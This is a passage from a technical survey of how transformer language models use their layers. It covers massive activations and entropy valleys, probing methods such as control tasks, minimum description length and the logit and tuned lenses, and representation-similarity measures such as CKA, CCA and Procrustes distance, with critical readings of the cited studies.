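The ablation may also have left LLaMA3 8B unable to predict text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, performed a similar ablation on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative. They found the direction along which its middle-layer hidden states vary most and removed that direction from the output of one early feed-forward network. The model's loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9 nats per token, where guessing uniformly among its roughly 128,000 tokens would give 11.8. If the ablation in LLaMA3 8B did comparable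 damage, the content tokens of a working model may be arranged differently from those measured in the entropy curve.

Models differ in how much they depend on their massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting these activations to zero seriously harmed LLaMA-2-7B, moderately harmed Falcon-7B and apparently did not harm Falcon-2-11B.

### Three proposed phases

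From these results Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built a theory of how decoders use their depth, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine.

In the first phase, from 0 to about 20% of depth, there are no massive activations yet and attention spreads widely, so tokens pick up context from one another. The length of this phase varies considerably, and in some models it ends after the first layer.

The second phase, from 20% to 85% of the model's depth, begins when the massive activation appears. Many heads now attend mostly to the BOS token, which limits further mixing, and the entropy is low.

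In the last phase, from 85% to 100% of depth, the norms even out, mostly because the content tokens' norms rise while the BOS norm levels off or falls. The rise in the content tokens' norms begins at 40–60% of depth. The ratio between the BOS and content norms drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10, and the entropy recovers. Attention becomes sharp and local, with many heads attending to the current token or the one before it. Bloom 1.7B, the only one of the six models without rotary position embeddings (which supply position information within attention), returns to broad mixing instead.

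Gemma 7B reaches the same pattern in a different way. Its token norms start high, and the early layers reduce the norms of all tokens except BOS.

The three phases describe the measured norms and attention patterns reasonably well, though the percentages are rough averages. There is much less support for Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' suggestion that a few dominant directions in the middle phase preserve high-level context and discard redundancies. The dominant direction is essentially that of BOS, and because the BOS state is the same for every text, it can't preserve the context of any particular prompt.

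### What is left for the content tokens

Delisle and Tan's measurements come closest to showing what the other tokens do. They studied how much massive activations distort the scores of sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into interpretable features. They pooled the middle-layer hidden states of up to 128 Wikipedia texts, subtracted the mean, and calculated the share of variance along the top direction. They then repeated this without the first position of each text.

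| Model | Top direction's share, all tokens | Share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, one token position per text made a single direction dominant, about as clearly as in the 100-token example. No single direction stands out among the remaining tokens.

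The other three models probably have large-norm tokens in other positions too, which would make their content tokens appear to have collapsed onto a line. For Gemma-2-2B, the share falls to 14.9% when the tokenizer's special tokens are also excluded. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a later model in the Qwen family, the share at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9% when the 0.8% of tokens with norms more than five times the median were removed.

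In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the top direction held 88% of the variance in texts of 128 tokens, 67% at 512 tokens and 33% at 2,049 tokens. Each time the text gets four times longer, the ratio of this variance to all the rest falls by a factor of about four (from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.5). This pattern is expected if each text contains a few tokens with huge activations, however long it is, and the ordinary tokens dilute their share of the variance.

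Delisle and Tan also tested whether the dominant direction stores information about the text. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced every token's coordinate along this direction with the average for that position across texts, and the loss stayed at 2.600. Using one average for all positions, which removes the large value at BOS, raised the loss to 4.610. The model's predictions therefore depend on the large value at BOS but not on anything text-specific along that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position averages raised the loss, from 2.578 to 4.437, which makes sense if its large tokens appear at different positions in different texts.

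Layer normalisation is another reason not to read too much into the valley. The valley appears in the residual stream, but each layer's attention and feed-forward parts read a normalised copy of the stream, in which all tokens have roughly the same length. Rescaling BOS to norm 1 in the 100-token example returns the entropy to its maximum. Something similar happens at the end of Pythia-160M, where the top direction's share falls from 64% after the last layer to 6% after the final normalisation.

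At least for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, these figures rule out a near-total collapse of the content tokens as the explanation for near-zero entropy. They do not show that content tokens keep the same effective rank at every depth, because they pool many texts and most of them come from a middle layer. Token representations can also narrow from 500 directions to 50 without any one direction becoming dominant.

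### A peak in the same layers

Other research had already found that hidden states are most complex in the middle layers. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) cites Valeriani and colleagues (2023), among others, for the finding that language models represent their inputs on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the model's width. It measured the intrinsic dimension of that surface across the layers of several models and found a distinct peak at intermediate depth. The peak was much smaller on random text and absent in untrained models. It was also near the boundary between layers whose hidden states did poorly on tests of syntax and meaning and layers whose hidden states did fairly well.

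*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) found that the peak in dimensionality moves between layers during training and settles at those whose hidden states best predict the brain activity of people listening to or reading language. Because the peak moves while the number of layers stays fixed, it can't simply be a product of the architecture. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) applied GRIDE, a recent estimator based on ratios of neighbour distances, to image captions in two newer models, Qwen3 and KaLM Embedding. Representations immediately after the last high-dimensional phase best predicted activity in the visual cortex.

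The compression valley also results from training. In Pythia-160M, the top direction's share rises from 5% at the embeddings to 93% by layer 3, while in randomly initialised copies it stays at 4–5% throughout. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the large BOS norm, the attention sinks and the low entropy all emerge in Pythia at around step 1,000 of 143,000.

A trained model can therefore show a valley and a peak in the same layers, and neither result has to be wrong. Intrinsic-dimension studies usually take one vector per text, often the last token's, so BOS isn't in the matrix. Suppose that 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each go through an invented model. At an early layer every token has norm 1, and at a middle layer BOS has grown to norm 100, while the content tokens of each text stay perpendicular. Suppose also that the last tokens of the 1,000 texts spread over 10 directions at the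 early layer and 40 at the middle one. The effective ranks would be:

| Rows of the matrix | Early layer | Middle layer | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tokens of one text | 100 | 1.1 | The model compresses |
| The 99 content tokens of one text | 99 | 99 | Nothing changes |
| The last tokens of 1,000 texts | 10 | 40 | The model expands |

Averaging over positions doesn't avoid the problem. At the middle layer, BOS contributes a vector of length 100/100 = 1 to each text's average, and the 99 content tokens together contribute one of length √99/100, or about 0.1. The effective rank of the dataset-level matrix is again about 1.1. But BOS contributes the same vector to every row, so subtracting the mean row removes that vector. Two studies using averaged hidden states could therefore report opposite results because only one centred its data.

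The last row of the table is the relevant one for judging whether the model keeps different inputs apart. The first row is mostly useful for finding massive activations.

### Base models and their chat versions

Fine-tuning seems to leave the massive activations of the middle layers almost unchanged. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* compared LLaMA2 and Mistral models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the massive activations had largely the same positions and values. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, where they disappeared from the newline token.

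Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at three sizes on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activation anywhere in the model was 7,968 in both 1.5B versions. In the instruction-tuned versions, it was slightly higher at 7B (13,312, up from 13,248) and lower at 32B (22,144, down from 30,848). The high plateau in the middle layers stayed within about half a percent, and the changes were mainly in the late layers. Differences between model families are much larger. The maximum is 35,328 in Qwen3-32B and 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

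Neither comparison measured entropy. By the theorem, though, the tuned model must have an entropy valley in the same place if BOS keeps its size in the middle layers and the content tokens don't grow by orders of magnitude. In the 100-token example, even a 29% fall in the BOS norm, from 100 to 71, would raise the entropy only from 0.10 to 0.18 nats. The sinks probably stay too, because they closely accompany massive activations in most models, but that is a guess from base models.

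Token-level entropy could hardly detect a change in the middle layers' representations, so it can't show that fine-tuning leaves them alone. Suppose that tuning squeezed the 99 content tokens of the example into 9 directions, with 11 tokens along each. Their own effective rank would fall from 99 to 9, but the entropy of the whole matrix would fall only from 0.100 to 0.077 nats, which is about the thickness of the line on a plot from 0 to 4.6. Measuring the effect of tuning on the content tokens requires leaving out the massive tokens or using a dataset-level matrix, whose rank can fall in the late layers after supervised fine-tuning.

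### Models with narrow middles

Transformers usually have the same width at every layer, but if the middle layers need fewer dimensions, they could be made narrower. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) built models with narrower middle layers in *Variable-Width Transformers*.

The first experiments compared models of 500 million parameters in several shapes. Some widened towards the middle, some narrowed towards the middle, and others widened or narrowed from the first layer to the last. Models with a narrow middle consistently did better, although the initial guess was that a wide middle would work best. In the final version, the narrowest layer is at 75% of depth and has 30% of the standard width. The first and last layers are wider than standard, so that the total number of parameters matches that of an ordinary transformer.

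The narrow-middle models had a lower loss than the constant-width models at every size. Narrowing the middle lowered the loss from 3.138 to 3.099 at 500 million parameters, from 2.751 to 2.726 at 2 billion, and from 2.726 to 2.710 in a model with 3 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. The average layer was 10–11% narrower, which reduces the memory a model needs for earlier tokens by the same proportion. From fitted curves, Wu and colleagues estimate that the design could match the 2-billion-parameter baseline with 22% less training computation. The 22% refers to arithmetic operations, and existing software would not yet deliver all of that saving because it assumes equal widths.

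The residual stream stays wide because coordinates that a narrow layer doesn't use bypass it unchanged, and later, wider layers use them again. The result therefore doesn't mean that all of the model's information about a text can pass through 30% of the width. Wu and colleagues also tried versions without this bypass. Filling the missing coordinates with zeros gave a loss of 3.124, 0.014 lower than the constant-width transformer, while predicting them with a learned projection gave 3.150, slightly worse than constant width. The zero-filled version is the closest to a real bottleneck, but its small advantage may not mean much because 3.124 is the best of several configurations.

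Wu and colleagues then measured the entropy of the 2-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia text. In the constant-width model, normalised entropy showed the usual dip to near zero in the middle layers. In the narrow-middle model, it fell in the early layers but never came near zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the narrow layers push the network to use its dimensions more evenly. The narrow layers might equally have kept the largest tokens from growing so far beyond the rest, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the entropy curve alone.

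Either way, the model without the deep entropy valley predicted text better. Token-level entropy is commonly near zero in trained decoders, but a decoder can evidently predict text at least as well without such low entropy.

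## Where a probe can read information

Entropy measures how a layer's hidden states spread over their directions, not whether they contain particular information, such as the sentiment of a film review. To test for that information, researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states and measure how often it is right. A probe can be trained to predict any labeled property, from a word's part of speech to which of two answers people prefer.

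For sentiment in a 32-layer model, a researcher would typically do the following:

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Run 10,000 labelled reviews through it and save one vector per review at every layer, either the last token's hidden state or an average over tokens.
3. Train a separate classifier for each layer on 8,000 of the reviews. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant and turns the result into probabilities.
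4. Use another 1,000 reviews to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights.
5. Measure accuracy on the last 1,000 reviews and plot the 32 results against relative depth.

Each layer gets its own probe, so it doesn't matter if two layers represent sentiment along different directions.

### Why accuracy can rise with depth

Depth profiles from probes often rise, which looks odd if layers can't add information about the input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolved this by defining information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted decoders:

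$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family can reach when it sees *X*, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without *X*. When half the reviews are positive, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.9 bits at layer 4 and 0.3 bits at layer 20, linearly usable information has grown from 0.1 to 0.7 bits. If the family includes every possible decoder, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information, which can't increase from one layer to a later one.

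Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Similarly, the hidden states in a transformer's early layers contain the whole text, but a linear probe can't yet extract much information from them.

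A linear probe would gain nothing from a layer that only applied a linear map to each vector, because the probe could include that map in its own weights. A rise in a linear probe's accuracy therefore points to non-linear processing or, when the probe sees only one token position, to attention bringing in information from other positions. With limited data, rescaling can also make a probe easier to train. A fall in a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that a layer has erased information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high mutual information with a property but little linearly usable information about it, if it encodes the property in a highly non-linear form.

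### When the probe learns the task itself

With enough training data, a powerful probe can learn to predict a property that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model rather than a transformer, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

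A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, and accuracy on the real tags was 97.2%. Dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

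Selectivity also ranked the layers in the opposite order from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the embeddings, so a probe there can rely more on memorised words. The higher selectivity doesn't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better, because it comes entirely from a 6-point fall in accuracy on the control task.

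*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag, so the best solution is a lookup table, unlike in real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained the labels by prompting the model instead of adding a classifier, and still reached 74.48% on random tags, because hidden states carry word identity and the random tags depend on nothing else. Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

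A control is more informative when it targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the chain, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main comparison scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

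### How hard the property is to learn

A probe can reach the same final accuracy at two layers but need far more examples at one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs by treating it as a way to compress labels. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

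In the "online" version, Alice sends a first small block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next, larger one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* classes and blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

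where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. At one layer, the probe needs only 0.2 bits per label after seeing 10 examples, so the total is 10 + 990 × 0.2 = 208 bits. At another, it guesses until it has seen 500 examples and then does equally well, so the total is 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits. Final accuracy could be identical.

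Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, with a larger probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

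At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, even though the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in 8 of 10 probe designs at that layer, but code length was not shorter for them in any.

Which of the upper two layers had higher accuracy depended on the random seed. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. Code length consistently ranked the first layer higher, the opposite of what selectivity suggests. For a depth profile, code length seems a better guide than selectivity because it directly measures how easily a probe learns the property at each layer. Selectivity combines this with how easily the probe can identify words.

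### Readable information may go unused

A probe can read information at a layer even if nothing later in the model uses it. Better controls don't solve this problem, because the information is present at that layer. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as activation patching.

A linear probe's failure to read information doesn't show that the model can't use it. Later layers contain attention and non-linear functions, and may easily extract something that a linear classifier misses.

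### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is a quick way to inspect a middle layer without labels or training. It takes a hidden state $h^l$ from layer *l*, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$, and treats the resulting scores as a prediction of the next token. The tuned lens, introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), first passes the hidden state through a linear map and a constant shift, which it learns separately for each layer:

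$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,\text{LN}(h^l) \qquad\qquad \text{tuned lens: } W_U\,\text{LN}(A_l h^l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final one, while the model itself stays frozen.

The logit lens works only if the middle layer already uses roughly the same coordinates as the last layer. If the hidden states at layer 12 were the same as the final ones but with the coordinates in a different order, the logit lens would produce nonsense. A matrix that restored the order would still recover the prediction exactly, and a linear probe for sentiment would do equally well at both layers.

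On a sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B's 32 layers, but the tuned lens did. The logit lens also failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM. A low logit-lens score in the middle layers is therefore not evidence that the model has lost information there.

A poor tuned-lens score is more informative than a poor logit-lens score, but only about next-token prediction. A sentence's grammar may be easy to read from a layer before the next-token prediction has formed. Such a layer would score well with a syntax probe and poorly with either lens.

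### Middle layers against the last

Many applications take their features from the last layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), with models including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention. Some middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had reported an improvement of at least 2% with smaller versions of Pythia and Mamba and with LLM2Vec, a decoder tuned to produce text embeddings.

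Only 10 of the 32 tasks were ordinary classification. The rest involved clustering, ranking or comparing texts, where the benchmark mostly uses distances or angles between vectors and trains no decoder. A single direction with very large values can distort those distances, but a trained probe can learn to ignore it. The last layer may therefore be bad for measuring distances but still suitable for reading a property with a probe.

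Skean and colleagues connect the advantage of middle layers to the compression valley, and suggest that those layers discard noise and keep relevant information. In Pythia 410M, they found that entropy and their other measures correlated strongly with task scores across the layers. But a model has only a few dozen layers, and almost any two quantities that peak or dip in the middle will correlate. The middle layers also score best in BERT, where entropy stays high throughout, so their advantage doesn't seem to require the valley.

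The researchers compared tuned models with their base models by entropy and robustness to typing errors, not by task scores. An LLM2Vec version of Llama 3 8B with unsupervised tuning had higher token-level entropy than the base model, while one with further supervised tuning had lower. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra mathematical pre-training and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, had higher entropy than Qwen 2.5. The researchers take the higher entropy to mean that the model preserves more context, but that is a lot to infer from a measure that a single large token can dominate.

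### The generalization ridge

In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and Medium, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on generation tasks. At each layer, they estimated the mutual information between the last token's hidden state and the embedding of the correct next token. The estimate rose through the early and middle layers, peaked before the final layer and then fell. They call the peak the generalization ridge and argue that the layers after it increasingly memorise the training data.

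Their most detailed results come from an arithmetic task. GPT-2 Small saw sequences whose numbers rose by a fixed step and wrapped around at 13, mixed with irrelevant numbers, and had to predict the last one. The unfamiliar test sequences wrapped around at other values between 5 and 25. To get an accuracy for each layer, Chang and colleagues stopped the model there and read out an answer:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
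|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.155 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.259 | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| 9 | 0.294 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100.0% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100.0% | 41.4% |

These figures don't support the interpretation well. Accuracy on unfamiliar sequences falls by 14 points between layers 10 and 11, although the information estimate stays level. Between layers 11 and 12, the estimate drops by more than half, but accuracy hardly changes. It's also unclear why layer 8 gets 40.7% of unfamiliar sequences right but none of the familiar ones. If the early exits use the model's own output matrix, as they usually do, the accuracies have the same weakness as the logit lens.

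The estimator probably explains some of the mismatch. It compares the similarities among hidden states with the similarities among target embeddings, and uses no decoder. If two inputs have perpendicular target vectors of length 1, and their hidden states are also perpendicular and of length 1, the estimate is 0.56 nats. If the hidden states have length 1 but are only 0.1 apart, the estimate is 0.02 nats, even though a linear classifier can separate the two inputs perfectly in both cases. The last layer could therefore lower the estimate just by adding a large component that all hidden states share.

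When Chang and colleagues deliberately overfitted Llama 3.1 8B by training it for too long on a question-answering dataset, the estimate rose again in the final layers. They attributed this to memorisation as well. Their explanation is hard to refute because it uses memorisation to account for both a fall and a rise in the estimate.

A separate experiment changed the model's computation, which gives it more weight than the information estimates. Chang and colleagues multiplied each layer's contribution to the residual stream by a learned coefficient:

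$$z^{(l)} = z^{(l-1)} + \beta_l \cdot \text{block}^{(l)}(z^{(l-1)})$$

Each layer's coefficient $\beta_l$ started at 1, and all the other weights stayed frozen. The coefficients were trained once on familiar data and once on unfamiliar data. In GPT-2 Small, the final layer's coefficient was lower with unfamiliar data on both the arithmetic task and a family-relationships task. This is decent evidence that the last layer of these tuned models is partly specialised to the tuning data, but it doesn't distinguish the layers at the ridge from the others.

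The peak depends on the set-up. GPT-2 Small had none when cut to 8 layers, a shallow one with 9 and a clear one with all 12. When Chang and colleagues used base versions of Qwen and Llama and estimated information about a whole news summary instead of the next token, the peak came in the early to intermediate layers. Because the target and the training both changed, comparing the two peaks gives little evidence about whether fine-tuning moves the peak.

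### Probing at 60% depth

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of layer matters as much as the choice of vector within it in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They used nine frozen models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. At each layer, they trained linear probes for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages on eight vectors, such as the attention output, the normalised copies and the residual stream. They averaged over ordinary tokens only, so the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token could not distort the result.

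The best vector was nearly always the normalised copy of the residual stream that the feed-forward network reads. At 60% depth, this copy beat the final-layer residual stream in all nine models, by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points (2.44 on average), and in 77.8% of the 216 combinations of model and task. The residual stream at 60% depth gained only about half a point on average over the final layer, with changes ranging from −1.1 to +1.3 points.

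The model computes the normalised copy from the stream partway through the same layer, so the copy can't contain any information that the stream lacks. But the information is easier for a probe to use in the copy. One likely reason is that normalisation stops tokens with very large norms from dominating the average. Qwen3 8B, which had the biggest gain, is from a family in which some tokens beyond the first position have very large norms.

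The recommended 60% depth is a compromise between about 70%, which was best for Qwen3, and about 50%, which was best for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Odonnat and colleagues chose this average after seeing the test results, so the rule will probably yield somewhat less than 2.44 points on new models or tasks. The rule is also for classification with averaged tokens, so it may not hold for a probe on the last token.

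For studying bottlenecks, the comparison within a layer is more useful than the recommended depth. Two versions of nearly the same vector at the same depth can score 2 or 3 points apart, so a dip of that size in a depth profile may come from how a researcher prepared the vectors.

Their only test before and after fine-tuning used a vision model. Before tuning, probes were most accurate at the middle layers when the images differed a lot from the pre-training data. After tuning on those images, probe accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, up to the last. Supervised fine-tuning might have the same effect on a language model, but this experiment didn't test that.

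### When a dip would count as a bottleneck

Suppose a linear probe on the last token scores 85% at 30% depth, 78% at 55% depth and 86% at 80% depth. The drop at 55% depth would not by itself show that the property passes through a bottleneck there.

Whether the dip is meaningful depends first on the size of the test set. If the scores are treated as independent, a 7-point difference is less than two standard errors with 200 test examples and about four with 1,000. The dip should also persist across random seeds and appear in code length as well as accuracy. It should remain after the researcher retunes the weight penalty at that layer and tries the normalised copy.

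If the 55% result does persist, the layer still hasn't lost the information, because later layers have no other source for it. The information may be at other tokens, from which attention later copies it to the last one. Probing those tokens would show this. It may also be at the last token in a non-linear form, in which case a small non-linear probe should recover it, provided that the probe does badly on a suitable control task. Either result would mean that the 55% reflects a real bottleneck for a linear probe on the last token, but not for the model.

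Testing whether fine-tuning has made a property harder to read requires a new probe trained on the tuned model's hidden states. A probe trained on the base model may fail on the tuned one only because the relevant direction has moved, in which case the new probe would recover the accuracy. If the new probe's accuracy dips at a layer where the base model's showed no dip, fine-tuning has made the property harder to read at that layer.

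## Where representations change, measured by similarity

Similarity measures take two sets of hidden states for the same inputs and score how alike they are. Unlike probes, they don't need a target property or labels to train on, so researchers can search for changes without deciding in advance what might have changed.

Similarity measures can be used in two ways. Comparing each layer of the base model with the same layer of the tuned model shows what fine-tuning changed, with one score per layer. Comparing each layer of a single model with every other layer shows where the breaks within that model are. For a 32-layer model, this gives a 32 × 32 grid of scores, usually drawn as a heat map. Neighbouring layers that all resemble one another appear as a square block, and the edge between two blocks is a break. A break at layer 12 of the base model doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning will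 change layer 12.

### Linear CKA

Two models may hold the same information in different coordinates, so comparing their hidden states number by number can miss the similarity. To avoid this problem, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA compares how the inputs relate to one another in each model's hidden states.

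Let *X* be a matrix with one row for each of *n* inputs, holding their hidden states at one layer, and let *Y* hold hidden states for the same inputs at another layer or in another model. First subtract each column's mean. The product $XX^\top$ is then an *n* × *n* table of dot products, in which a large entry means that two inputs have similar hidden states. $YY^\top$ is the corresponding table for the other set, and it has the same size even if the two models have different widths. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives

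$$\sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}(YY^\top)_{ij} = \text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the size of each table turns this into the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The score is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

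Rotating the hidden states replaces *X* with *XU*, where $UU^\top$ is the identity matrix. The table of dot products becomes $XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so the CKA score stays the same. Multiplying every hidden state by the same number doesn't change the score either, because the factor cancels. A probe trained on the base model may therefore fail on the tuned version even when their CKA is 1, since fine-tuning might have rotated the direction the probe uses.

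CKA is sensitive to stretching some directions more than others. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances in the ratio *M* to 1 at one layer and 1 to *M* at another. Their CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, or 0.20 for *M* = 10. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses this expression to show that raw CKA can approach 0 for closely related representations. In a network with ReLU activations, rescaling individual features doesn't change the function the network computes if the next layer's weights compensate.

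### Measures that ignore other things

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also builds a table of similarities between inputs for each set and then compares the tables. It often uses correlations or cosines instead of dot products, so the length of a hidden state doesn't matter. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that RSA can be sensitive to rotation. This is true of RSA with correlations, because rotating the data can change each vector's average coordinate, but not of RSA with cosines.

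Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each of the two sets of representations so that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way and averages the correlations across all pairs. A direction with tiny variance counts as much as one with huge variance, because invertible linear transformations, including uneven stretching, don't change the result.

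CCA scores don't change under invertible linear maps, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that this makes CCA useless when the hidden states have more dimensions than there are inputs. With 1,000 texts and a width of 4,096, such a map can generally turn any layer's matrix into any other's, so CCA must give all those layers the same score. Two variants reduce the problem. SVCCA drops the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, and PWCCA weights each correlation by how much its direction contributes to the hidden states.

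Procrustes distance rotates one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the squared distance that remains:

$$\min_R \lVert Y - XR \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_*$$

Here *R* is a rotation or reflection, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Scaling both matrices to size 1 first keeps the result between 0 and 2. Procrustes distance and CKA both depend on $Y^\top X$, but CKA squares its singular values before adding them, which gives the largest directions much more weight.

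If a layer has half its variance along one direction and 1% along each of 50 others, deleting those 50 directions removes anything they encoded. CKA between the original and what remains is still 0.99, while the Procrustes distance is 0.59 out of a maximum of 2.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran a similar test on BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted the last layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and recorded when each measure showed a bigger difference between the original and reduced layers than between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They also trained a sentiment probe, which scored 80% before any deletion (chance was 50%).

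| Measure | Components deleted before the measure registered it | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA looks best here, but it did badly when the differences should have been small. By its measure, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish the other network's layer 7 from layers only three steps away, and Procrustes distance could distinguish it from layers four or five steps away. In further tests that compared the measures with differences in accuracy, Procrustes distance did consistently well, except in one set of tests where every measure failed.

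### One large vector

CKA gives more weight to large directions, which matters a great deal in transformers because many have massive activations on the BOS token. For example, imagine two sets of hidden states for the same 100 tokens. In both, one token has a vector of norm 100, and the other 99 have vectors of norm 1 perpendicular to it. In the first set, these 99 vectors lie along a single line, with nouns on one side and all other words on the other. In the second set, the side depends on whether the word has an even number of letters. The sets are unrelated apart from the large vector.

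Subtracting the mean leaves the large token at 99 along its own direction and every other token at −1. That direction therefore has a total squared length of 99² + 99 = 9,900 in each set, and the line with the other tokens has about 99. The large direction is the only thing the tables share, which gives

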